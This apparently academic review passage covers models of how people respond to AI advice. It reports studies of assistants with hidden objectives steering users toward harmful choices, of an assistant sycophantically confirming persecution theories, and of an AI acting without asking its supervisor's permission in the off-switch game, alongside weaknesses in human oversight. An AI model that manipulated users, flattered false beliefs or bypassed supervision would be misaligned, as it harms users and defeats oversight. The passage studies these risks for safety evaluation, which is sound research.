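Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how talking to an assistant with a hidden objective affects people's decisions. They assigned 233 participants to either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each set had three imagined scenarios, and each scenario had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants: a neutral one that tried to benefit the user, one with a hidden objective, and one with both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants moved to a harmful option or to the best one.

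| Shift after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

With the neutral assistant as the baseline, the hidden objective alone has an influence score of 0.33 for financial decisions and 0.30 for emotional ones. The corresponding effect sizes are both 0.68 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large. (The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden objective in financial decisions. Those figures would imply an effect size of 0.54, so the ones in the table are probably right.)

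A rational model's prediction depends on what participants knew, and they didn't know that the assistant was pushing a harmful option. If they had, rational participants would have avoided whatever it recommended, and every move to a harmful option under its influence would count as excess. Suppose instead that someone has no idea which of the four options is best, and thinks the assistant either recommends the best one or deliberately recommends a harmful one. Following the advice is better than guessing if they think the assistant has more than a one in four chance of being honest. Most people who sign up for a study with a helpful-sounding assistant would put the chance much higher. A rational model with ordinary trust therefore also predicts large shifts, at least among participants without firm views of their own.

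The experiment clearly shows that people are vulnerable to such assistants, but it can't show how much of the effect came from misplaced trust and how much from psychological pressure. Giving an assistant explicit tactics added almost nothing to the rate of harmful shifts, which fits the trust explanation. This is weak evidence, because the assistant with only a hidden objective may have used similar tactics anyway. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. Among participants making financial decisions, 13% of those who used the assistant with only a hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who used the one with tactics. The two groups still made harmful shifts at about the same rate, so the second group's greater suspicion evidently did little to protect it.

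Perfect rationality is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 28% of financial decisions moved to a harmful option after participants used the neutral assistant. Some of these shifts may be noise, especially since the scenarios were imaginary and participants had nothing at stake.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by telling some participants what the assistant was trying to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does something similar. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them, and uses changes in belief to test an interface that discloses manipulative tactics during the conversation. If disclosure removed most of the shift, ignorance of the AI's policy would be the main cause. Any remaining shift would have another cause, such as emotional pressure or a failure to act on the warning.

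### Disempowerment without a change in behaviour

All of these comparisons start from a change in what people choose or believe. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They explicitly distinguish this from behaviour change. Someone who switches from navigating by the stars to using GPS changes their behaviour and loses a skill, but isn't disempowered under this definition.

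An AI assistant can also mislead someone and still have an influence score of 0. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Suppose this person was already going to support it, and an AI assistant convinces them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. Their decision stays the same, so the influence score is 0, but they now support the development because of a false belief.

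Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. They found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that people had acted against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

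The most common way the assistant could distort users' beliefs was by agreeing with what they already thought. In some conversations it "confirmed" elaborate theories of persecution. If an assistant confirms every suspicion, its agreement is not evidence that any of them is true. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so user approval is a poor test for manipulation.

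This approach doesn't need a model of rational choice, but it needs an account of what each person authentically values, which is at least as hard to observe as β or a level of reasoning. When it measures potential, it also doesn't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, so a conversation can look dangerous even if it changes nothing.

### The person in the law

Courts and legislators also have to choose a model of the person. EU consumer law judges commercial practices by their effect on an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) discusses a case about how rational this consumer is. An Italian bank offered customers optional insurance when they signed for a loan, covering risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority fined the bank €4.7 million,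 arguing that the bank's framing made the loan and the insurance look like a single offer.

The Italian Council of State asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the average consumer was *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, or should also reflect findings about the limits of human rationality. A court that assumed a perfectly rational consumer could never find that framing alone had distorted a decision. In November 2024, the Court replied that the average consumer can be subject to cognitive biases. But the risk of a bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair, and national authorities must establish that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert call this a cautious adaptation and think the threshold remains high.

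The rational person in the excess formula sets how much influence counts as legitimate, whereas a court uses the average consumer to decide whether a practice had an effect at all. A practice that would distort only the behaviour of less careful people isn't unfair. Suppose 40% of customers believe an adviser that recommends everything, and the other 60% ignore it. The adviser's influence score is 0.4, but a court that took the average consumer to be one of the sceptics would find no distortion. National courts rely on their own judgment of how the average consumer would react, so a small change in that judgment could reverse the verdict.

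The EU AI Act applies a similar idea in Article 5(1)(a), which bans certain manipulative AI practices. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only when several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and these must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must also cause harm or be reasonably likely to, and the Act requires the harm to be significant.

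Algolia's *Article 5*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, gives the legislators' definition of distortion. The system must cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and must do so by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision". The adopted wording differs only slightly. Requiring a different decision is essentially Dahl's comparison. Requiring an impaired ability resembles the excess, but with an informed person in place of a perfectly rational one.

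The Act's treatment of intent is less clear. It covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but also techniques whose effect is to distort behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could be attributed to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or foreseeable effects. Using foreseeable effects would require predicting how people respond, and therefore a response model.

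In the approval case, an adviser that recommends everything to a person who believes it would probably impair their ability to make an informed decision. The committed policy is harder to judge because the person knows more than they would with no adviser but less than they would with an honest one, and the ban's wording doesn't specify which comparison to make. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, announced in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), are not binding, so an authoritative answer would have to come from the Court of Justice.

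## Which model describes people best

The response model that best predicts people's choices isn't necessarily the best one for judging whether an AI system is safe. Researchers can find out which model predicts best by fitting several to part of the data and testing them on the rest. Models that combine noisy choice with limited reasoning have usually predicted better than models with only one of the two, and models learned from large amounts of data have done better still. But almost all the data come from short experiments, so it is much less clear how well any of these models would predict someone's response to an AI system they talk to every day. Figures in this section without a cited source are illustrative calculations.

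### Combining noise with limited reasoning

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared five models in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, using 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier experiments. For each test, they estimated a model's parameters from nine-tenths of the games, then calculated the probability the model gave to people's choices in the remaining tenth. A model with many parameters can't score well just by fitting chance patterns in the data, because those patterns don't carry over to new games.

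Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to at least one action that someone took. Wright and Leyton-Brown could score it only after adding a chance that players choose at random, and this random part made up well over half of the prediction in the version that fitted best.

Models with only noise, such as quantal response equilibrium, did best on some of the ten experiments, and models with only limited reasoning, such as level-k, did best on others. Quantal level-k, which the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, combines the two and did better overall than either kind. Its players are at level 0, 1 or 2, and those above level 0 respond noisily to what they expect others to do. A simpler version did slightly better still. It has only two parameters, β and the average number of steps of reasoning, and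 each player responds noisily to the actual mix of players at lower levels.

On the pooled data, this simpler version assigned people's choices about 10¹¹⁰ times the probability that random guessing did, compared with 10⁹⁰ times for a cognitive hierarchy without noise. These factors are so large because they multiply over many choices. Even if each factor covers only the tenth of the data used in one test, or about 1,400 choices, the best model assigns a typical choice a probability only about 20% higher than guessing does. In a game with three options, which most of these were, that means 40% instead of 33%, so the model still leaves most of an individual's behavior unexplained.

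A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the parameters mean what their names suggest. In quantal level-k, the estimated β was 0.16 per cent of payoff (the coin) for level-1 players, but level-2 players acted as if it were 0.05. With 10 cents at stake, level-1 players would therefore pick the better option 83% of the time, while level-2 players would expect them to do so only 62% of the time. Level-2 players may really underestimate others. But they may also expect to meet some level-0 players, and the model has no other way to represent that expectation. (Wright and Leyton-Brown say that a β estimated in cents should be divided by 100 for payoffs in dollars. It should be multiplied by 100, but their results don't depend on this because they converted all payoffs to cents.)

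The share of level-0 players is similarly hard to interpret. It was estimated at 32% under quantal level-k and 18% under plain level-k, where it could be from 1% to 42%. Plain level-k has a fixed error rate, and a few people choosing at random produce much the same data as everyone making occasional random errors. These level-0 players also differ from the level-0 person in the approval case, who follows all advice.

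### Letting β vary from game to game

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected far more data on a narrower class of games. They generated 2,416 games in which each player has two options. They recruited 4,900 people online to play 20 games each, and 4,673 finished. The players saw all the payoffs in a table, met a new partner in every game and learned no results until the end. One game, chosen at random, determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

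Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from a game's payoffs alone, what share of people choose each option. The network had no built-in theory of how people decide. They then scored every other model on "completeness", a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the network gets 100%. All the scores come from games not used to fit the models.

| Model | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
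| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noise | 77.5% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and a separate belief about others' noise | 86% |
| Level 3 with the same additions | 86.5% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion and the separate belief | 86% |
| Level 2 with the same additions, own β varies by game | 94% |
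| Level 2 with the same additions, own β and belief about others' β vary by game | 96% |
| Mix of levels, β and belief about others' β all vary by game | 97% |

The score for Nash equilibrium overstates how well it predicts people's choices, because it measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with those choices. Nash equilibrium had a squared error of 0.163, which is worse than the 0.088 for guessing.

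Once the models included risk aversion and a belief about other people's noise, models with two steps of reasoning, three steps and full equilibrium scored almost the same. This shows that some kinds of data provide little information about depth of reasoning. It doesn't contradict Wright and Leyton-Brown, whose games mostly had more options.

Letting β differ between games brought the largest improvement after that. A small neural network computed a β from each game's payoffs, and the researchers put it into the usual formula. People responded sharply to differences in payoff in some games and weakly in others. Letting the belief about others' noise vary as well improved the model much less.

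To find out what makes a game difficult, Zhu and colleagues looked for features associated with a low β. β was lower when the payoffs varied more, when the better option depended heavily on what the other player did, and when finding the equilibrium took more steps. It was higher when one equilibrium gave both players the most they could get. An index of complexity built from these features accounted for about a third of the variation in β.

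In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people again responded less sharply to payoffs in the games that the index rated as complex. They also took longer over these games and were less sure of their choices. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 for time and 0.24 for uncertainty, but they support the view that a low β partly reflects difficulty. Using one value of β for every decision a user might face is therefore probably a mistake, even if the payoffs are scaled correctly.

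### A language model trained on experiments

Centaur is a large-scale attempt to predict people's choices from data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, turned 160 psychology experiments into text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. Centaur takes as input the instructions and what the participant has done so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next response.

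Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In all but one experiment, it predicted choices better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

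Predicting new participants' choices in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test, so Centaur was also tested on experiments that had been changed. It had been trained on a task about spaceships searching for treasure, and it also did well on a version about magic carpets, scoring 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. It also did well when a gambling task had three options instead of two. When it played a gambling task from start to finish without being given any human choices, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people.

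Critics doubted that Centaur was responding to the tasks at all. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests on the four tasks where it had matched people best. With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions told it to answer "J" every time, although a participant who followed that rule would have behaved differently. When the researchers deleted everything except the participant's earlier choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. It did best with the real instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but a person's past choices alone were often enough for a good prediction.

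According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the critics didn't address Centaur's success with held-out participants. But those participants had received the same instructions as everyone else, so that success doesn't answer the criticism. The magic-carpet and three-option tests are better evidence against it.

Other objections concern how Centaur reaches its predictions. The comment *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks basic limits of human thinking and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the theoretical claims that Binz and colleagues based on Centaur's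 predictions. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compares Centaur with leading language models and with models trained on progressively more specific human data, to find what limits their ability to reproduce a human-like process.

For measuring influence, the instruction test matters more than whether Centaur thinks like a person, because an evaluator wants to know what users would do if an AI system behaved differently. A model that relies mainly on a user's past choices could predict their next choice well while the system stays the same but fail when it changes. The fixed response table had this weakness too. But Centaur has an advantage over the Boltzmann formula because it takes text as input, so it can in principle distinguish a warm recommendation from a cold one.

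*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) concludes that, given enough data, machine learning can predict human decisions better than traditional theories, but that the learned models probably improve when they draw on psychology. This fits well with the results from Zhu and colleagues, whose best theory-based model came within three points of the neural network and lets an analyst see why it makes each prediction.

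### Attackers in security games

Security games were an early practical use of these models. A defender has too few guards to protect every target and commits to a random schedule. An attacker observes how often the guards cover each target and then picks one to attack. Researchers used these games to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and in Boston harbour, and against poachers in Uganda. They usually assumed that the attacker would respond perfectly, which is risky when the attackers are people.

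De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, survey the attempts to do better. One modeled attackers with quantal response. Another, MATCH, limited the defender's loss when the attacker deviated from the best choice, in proportion to what the attacker lost by deviating, without trying to predict the attacker's mistakes. De Nittis and Trovò describe MATCH as the best algorithm up to 2013.

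Researchers then changed the attacker's utility as well as adding noise. In place of the expected value of a target, they used a weighted sum,

w₁ × chance that guards cover it + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty,

and estimated the weights from experiments in which people played the attacker. This predicted their choices more accurately than expected value did. So part of the error in the earlier model came from assuming that people combine probabilities and payoffs correctly, and noise alone couldn't fix that.

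In a series of experiments, the new model's estimated weight on the chance of meeting guards was positive, as if people preferred well-guarded targets, although they actually attacked targets with moderate to very low protection. The researchers fixed this by changing the model to account for people misjudging probabilities. In the corrected model, people treated low and medium chances of meeting guards as lower than they were, and high chances as higher. Attackers who had succeeded also tended to attack similar targets in the next round, while those who had failed tended to avoid them.

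Later work often tested defences on simulated attackers. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network on past attacks so that the defender didn't have to assume a particular model of the attacker. They report an advantage over existing methods against attackers who aren't perfectly rational. But in their smallest games, the choice of model made almost no difference. Against attackers who saw probabilities as more equal than they were, a defence that assumed perfect rationality averaged −0.470, one that used the correct model averaged −0.468, and the learned one averaged −0.469. Simulated attackers follow whichever rule the researcher gives them, so these tests can't show which rule fits people, and Żychowski and Mańdziuk say there is no consensus on that.

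### Errors that don't average out

People in the security games consistently misjudged probabilities in the same direction. Such systematic errors can lead people to choose the worse of two options more than half the time, which a Boltzmann-rational person never does, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a user treats the risk of bad advice as the attackers treated the risk of meeting guards. One curve with the right shape replaces a probability p with p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 0.3 into about 0.16. In a variant of the approval case, approving a bad proposal has a value of −4 instead of −1, and 30% of recommended proposals are bad. Approving a recommended proposal is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, but this user values it at about +0.22. At β = 5, they approve 75% of recommendations, while a person with the same β who judged the risk correctly would approve 8%.

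An error can also be particular to one person. The Boltzmann policy distribution allows for this by assuming that people choose a way of acting and stick to it. Suppose people comply with a bad request 27% of the time on average, but most individuals either nearly always comply or nearly always refuse (a beta distribution with parameters 0.27 and 0.73). Someone who has complied four times then has an 85% chance of complying again, compared with 5% for someone who has refused four times. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 27% for both.

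To apply this idea to a real task, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random list of numbers into a complete way of playing *Overcooked*. Training rewarded the network for producing ways of playing that scored well but differed from one another. The model could then adjust its predictions to a player's actions during a game of less than three minutes. In all three kitchen layouts they tested, the standard Boltzmann model predicted real players' next actions no better than random, because players kept repeating the same inefficient moves.

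Laidlaw and Dragan also trained software partners on each model of the player. Partners trained on the new model worked better with a simulated human than partners trained on the standard model. Giving the partners a memory of what the player had done made little difference, although in theory it should have helped them adapt. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

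The new model describes individual habits better than errors that everyone shares, because it assumes at the start that good ways of acting are the most common. Until it has data on users' actions, it will predict that most of them judge a risk correctly, even if almost all of them underestimate it.

### Preferences or mistakes

Even perfect predictions of what someone does would not establish what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish their preferences from how well they pursue them. For example, suppose someone approves a certain kind of proposal 73% of the time. In the table, g is again the value to them of approving minus the value of rejecting, and a negative β means they tend to choose what is worse for them.

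| Explanation | g | β | Approval now | Approval if g rises by 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly prefers to approve, chooses carefully | 0.2 | 5 | 73% | 92% |
| Strongly prefers to approve, chooses carelessly | 1 | 1 | 73% | 79% |
| Slightly prefers to reject, tends to do the opposite | −0.2 | −5 | 73% | 38% |
| Acts from habit, whatever the payoffs | any | none | 73% | 73% |

All four explanations fit the person's behaviour equally well, and watching the same choice another thousand times wouldn't show which is right. They predict different responses if an AI system made approving more attractive. The system's influence score would be 0.19 for the careful chooser, 0.05 for the careless one, −0.35 for the contrary one and 0 for the person acting from habit.

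People sometimes keep doing what they would rather not do, so the contrary chooser is not absurd. Ruling it out requires an assumption about human nature that can't be inferred from the data.

The problem gets worse if the analyst can choose the noise freely, as Haile and colleagues' theorem about quantal response implies. Suppose one option is worth 1 less than another, yet people choose it 80% of the time. The analyst can attribute this to errors that raise the worse option's apparent value by 1.5 on 80% of occasions and lower it by 6 on the other 20%. These errors average zero, so they seem unbiased, and they explain the data exactly. By choosing new errors for each game, the analyst could explain any pattern of choices.

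Experimenters can work out β by setting the payoffs themselves, usually in money. Suppose they raise the payoff from approving by 0.3, and approval rises from 73% to 92%. The natural logarithm of the odds of approval then rises from 1 to 2.5, and dividing this change of 1.5 by 0.3 gives β = 5.

This works only if people care only about the money. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the feature most strongly linked to a low β was inequality, measured as a player's own highest possible payoff minus their partner's. Unequal games may be harder to think about, but some players may also have accepted less so that a partner with poorer prospects could have more, and that generosity would count as noise in the model.

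Another reply is to require the same error structure in every game. An analyst who estimates β from some games and predicts choices in others can't adjust the noise to fit each new result. Wright and Leyton-Brown's test works this way, so the success of their best model is evidence for it. Zhu and colleagues relaxed the requirement by letting β vary, but fixed the rule for how it varies before testing that rule on new games.

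Using a β from one task to infer preferences in another is riskier. If the second task is harder to think about, that β will be too high, and people will seem to mind a request less than they do.

Giving each person several tasks also helps, because it separates stable differences between people from momentary errors. Zhu and colleagues had 20 choices from each participant but modelled differences between games, not between participants. Even with separate models for each person, a stable mistake would look like a stable preference. Someone who takes the longer route to work every day may not know about the shorter one, or may like the view. Telling them about the shorter route could help show which is true, since they would probably switch if they had only lacked the information.

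### From games to conversations

Players in Zhu and colleagues' games had passed a quiz on the rules, could see every payoff and couldn't talk to the other player. Someone asking an AI system whether to change jobs has no table of payoffs, may have learned much of what they know about the options from the system itself, and may have consulted it for months. The system can change the conditions of their choice, which an experimenter would try to keep constant.

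In particular, it can change β. For a decision with two options, the chance of approval after the AI does a is

P(approve | a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(a) × g(a))),

where β(a) and g(a) may both depend on what the AI does. The contests mostly treat β as a property of the person or the game, so an analyst who takes a value from them assumes that β(a) is the same for everything the AI might do.

An AI can raise approval of a bad option just by lowering β, as in the earlier example of a confusing interface. When approving is the better option, an AI seeking approval would instead raise β by making the decision as clear as possible.

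However, confusing a person can raise approval only so far. In the approval case without advice, a person with β = 5 approves 12% of the time. Lowering β to zero raises this to only 50%, so confusion can never give the AI a score above 0.38. To get approval more than half the time, the AI has to change which option seems better.

Trust can raise the chance that a person approves a proposal from below 50% to above it, because trust mainly affects what people believe. If a person with β = 5 comes to trust the adviser completely, they are certain that a recommended proposal is good and approve it 99% of the time. Trust may also lower β, if people check less carefully once they rely on a system, but the change in belief is likely to matter more. A model that treated trust only as a change in β could not reproduce this rise in approval, because no positive β takes approval above 50% when approving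 seems worse than rejecting.

The evidence that β depends on difficulty is fairly good, at least for small games. The claim that time pressure also affects β is more speculative. People took longer over complex games, which suggests that hurrying them would make their choices noisier, but Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the time allowed. An AI system can create a sense of urgency in conversation, but how much this changes β for decisions that matter to people is unknown.

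Other findings suggest caution about applying numbers from one setting to another. People reasoned differently against language models than against other people, and small changes to the money request game changed how many steps of reasoning they seemed to take. In one of the ten experiments that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled, people played close to equilibrium in some games and far from it in slight variations of the same games.

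The more general findings probably do carry over. People respond to incentives, but imperfectly, and they make more mistakes when a decision is hard. They also have habits, and their beliefs about others are often wrong. To learn whether a particular β or share of level-1 reasoners applies to users of an AI system, researchers would have to measure it in conversations with that system.

### What good prediction means for safety

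The contests give a safety evaluator good reason not to predict people's behavior by assuming they are perfectly rational. Even if an AI system has an influence score of zero under that assumption, real users may still be doing what serves the system's objective.

The model with the best average accuracy isn't necessarily the safest one to use. Suppose 95% of the conversations in a data set involve an honest adviser and 5% involve a dishonest one that recommends everything. One model's predictions of approval are off by 1 percentage point for the honest adviser and 60 for the dishonest one, for an average error of about 4 points. A second model is off by 5 points for both. The first model would win a contest on average accuracy, but its error for the dishonest adviser is twelve times as large as the second's. A contest that held out whole advisers instead of individual users would be more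 informative for safety, because it would test the models on behaviour they hadn't seen.

An evaluator may also need a model as a standard for comparison, not just for prediction. The excess measure compares real people with a perfectly rational person, and even a model that predicted every user correctly couldn't provide that standard.

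## How a wrong model biases safety judgments, and ways to limit the error

An evaluator who estimates an AI system's influence before release has to pick a response model, and the evidence doesn't show which one is best. It therefore helps to know how wrong the estimate could be, and in which direction. Uncited figures in this section are illustrative calculations.

### The size of the error

The bias of an estimate is

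bias = score under the assumed model − score under the person's true responses.

A negative bias means the evaluator missed some influence, and a positive bias means they reported influence that isn't there. The table gives influence scores in the approval case for three advisers, who all recommend every good proposal but differ in how many bad ones they recommend. Ties go to approval, as before.

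| How the person responds | Adviser recommends no bad proposals | Adviser recommends 3/7 of bad proposals | Adviser recommends all bad proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes the adviser is honest, makes no errors | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Believes the adviser is honest, β = 5 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Knows the policy, perfectly rational | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Knows the policy, β = 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
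| Knows the policy, β = 5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Knows the policy, β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each column, the bias is the value in the assumed model's row minus the value in the true model's row. The largest errors are in the last column. If people believe the adviser but the evaluator assumes they are rational and informed, the bias is −1, so the estimate misses all of the adviser's influence. In the middle column, if informed people have a β of 5 but the evaluator assumes they are perfectly rational, the evaluator reports 0.60 instead of 0.18, more than three times the true value.

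Correcting one mistake can make an estimate worse. Suppose people believe the adviser is honest and have a β of 5, so the true score in the middle column is 0.48. An evaluator who assumes that people are rational and know the policy gets 0.60, which is 0.12 too high. If the evaluator then learns that people make errors and sets β to 5, but still assumes that they know the policy, the estimate falls to 0.18, which is 0.30 too low. The first estimate was closer because its two mistakes partly cancelled.

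The bias also differs between advisers, so it can reverse their ranking. For people who believe what they are told, the honest adviser has an influence of 0.30, and the one that recommends everything has an influence of 1.00. Under the rational model, the scores are 0.30 and 0. A developer who used that model to choose the less influential adviser would mistakenly release the one that recommends everything.

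Choosing the version with the lowest predicted score adds another error. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an adviser, each with a true score of 0.30, and the model's predictions scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.05 on average. The developer would release that version believing it was almost harmless, although it was no safer than the others. A new test of the chosen version on people would reveal the error, but running the same model again would not.

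### No model is cautious for every question

When the right model is uncertain, an evaluator might try to assume the worst. But which assumption is worst depends on the question.

When measuring how much power an AI system has over people, it is cautious to assume that people are easily influenced, for example that they follow every recommendation. The same assumption can overstate safety when measuring whether people can keep an AI agent under control. Suppose the agent's actions go ahead unless a supervisor stops them, and a separate monitoring system sends an alert whenever an action is harmful. A supervisor who follows every alert stops every harmful action, so the safeguard looks perfect. If half of all supervisors actually ignore the alerts, half of the harmful actions go ahead. The cautious assumption in this case is that supervisors often fail to act.

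The cautious choice of β also depends on what is being measured. Suppose stopping a harmful action is worth 0.2 more to the supervisor than letting it continue. The supervisor stops it 98% of the time at β = 20, 73% at β = 5 and 55% at β = 1, so a low β is the cautious assumption about oversight. For the best committed adviser in the approval case, a high β is cautious because the adviser's score rises with β. For pressure that works only through people's mistakes, like action B in the section on Boltzmann-rational choice, the cautious value is about 3, where the score is highest.

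Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found a similar pattern in simulations of computer security. A defender places decoys in a network, and an attacker picks a target, knowing how likely each decoy is. In one eight-machine network, the defender did worst against an attacker with β = 0.5, even when it knew the attacker's β and planned for it. Its payoff was −51.2, compared with −47.3 at β = 0.1 and −48.9 against a perfectly rational attacker. A defender who assumed that a perfectly rational attacker was the worst case would therefore have been wrong.

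The effect of the assumption also depends on who makes it. An evaluator who assumes that supervisors are prone to error will ask for more safeguards, but an AI system that assumes the same thing may stop asking its supervisor for permission. In the off-switch game, the system acted without asking once it assumed β was below 0.85.

An evaluator could assume that people are easily persuaded when assessing a claim about influence, and that they are unreliable supervisors when assessing a claim about oversight. This may exaggerate the danger, because the two assumptions describe different people. If half of a population follows every message and half ignores every message, an adviser that recommends everything has an influence score of 0.5, and supervisors stop half of the harmful actions. Assuming the worst case for each claim separately gives an influence score of 1 and no harmful actions stopped.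 But the same person might well trust a friendly adviser and ignore a monitor's alerts, so an evaluator would need data to rule out that combination.

### Wrong models in reward inference

The closest theory on the effects of a wrong model comes from reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system uses a response model in reverse to infer what people want from their choices. The results below date from 2021 to 2023, and the experiments use small simulated tasks and a video game, not conversations with language models.

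Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the response model has to be. They measured the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Their first result applies when actions vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as one likes in every situation, but whose inferred wants have a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

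The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data. In one example, the person behaves as the model predicts unless they have a particular kind of preference, which makes them vastly more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around the observed one. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to differ from the model in such a contrived way.

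Their second result is more encouraging. Under a certain condition,

average squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The condition requires the logarithm of each choice probability, plotted against the person's wants, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding never leads that person to prefer vanilla. Most natural models seem to satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation task that violates it.

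The constant c can make the bound very loose. Suppose a person decides whether to approve something whose value to them, g, lies between −1 and 1. For a Boltzmann-rational person, c is the smallest value of β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of approval. The multiplier 2/c is about 12 at β = 5 and about 2.4 million at β = 20. A careful person, with a high β, makes almost the same choices whether they want something moderately or very much, so a tiny error in the model can accompany a large error about what they want.

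The bound is loose even at β = 5. If g is 0.2 and the person's true β is 1, they approve 55% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 5 then infers g = 0.04. The error is 0.16, while the bound allows up to 0.95.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in practice. They collected demonstrations from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A second program inferred the pad's location from this behaviour. Its inferences steadily improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the result. This is reassuring, but the program had to infer only one number, and the test used a single policy trained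 on all ten players' demonstrations.

### Which errors matter

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies which mistakes are harmless when the analyst has unlimited data. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst is wrong only about β, the inferred rewards still rank every course of action correctly. For example, assuming half the true β doubles all the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

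If the analyst only needs to know which course of action is best for the person, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. It gives the right answer for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. The model of a perfectly rational person tolerates no error, and none of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how much the person cares about the future or how actions lead to outcomes.

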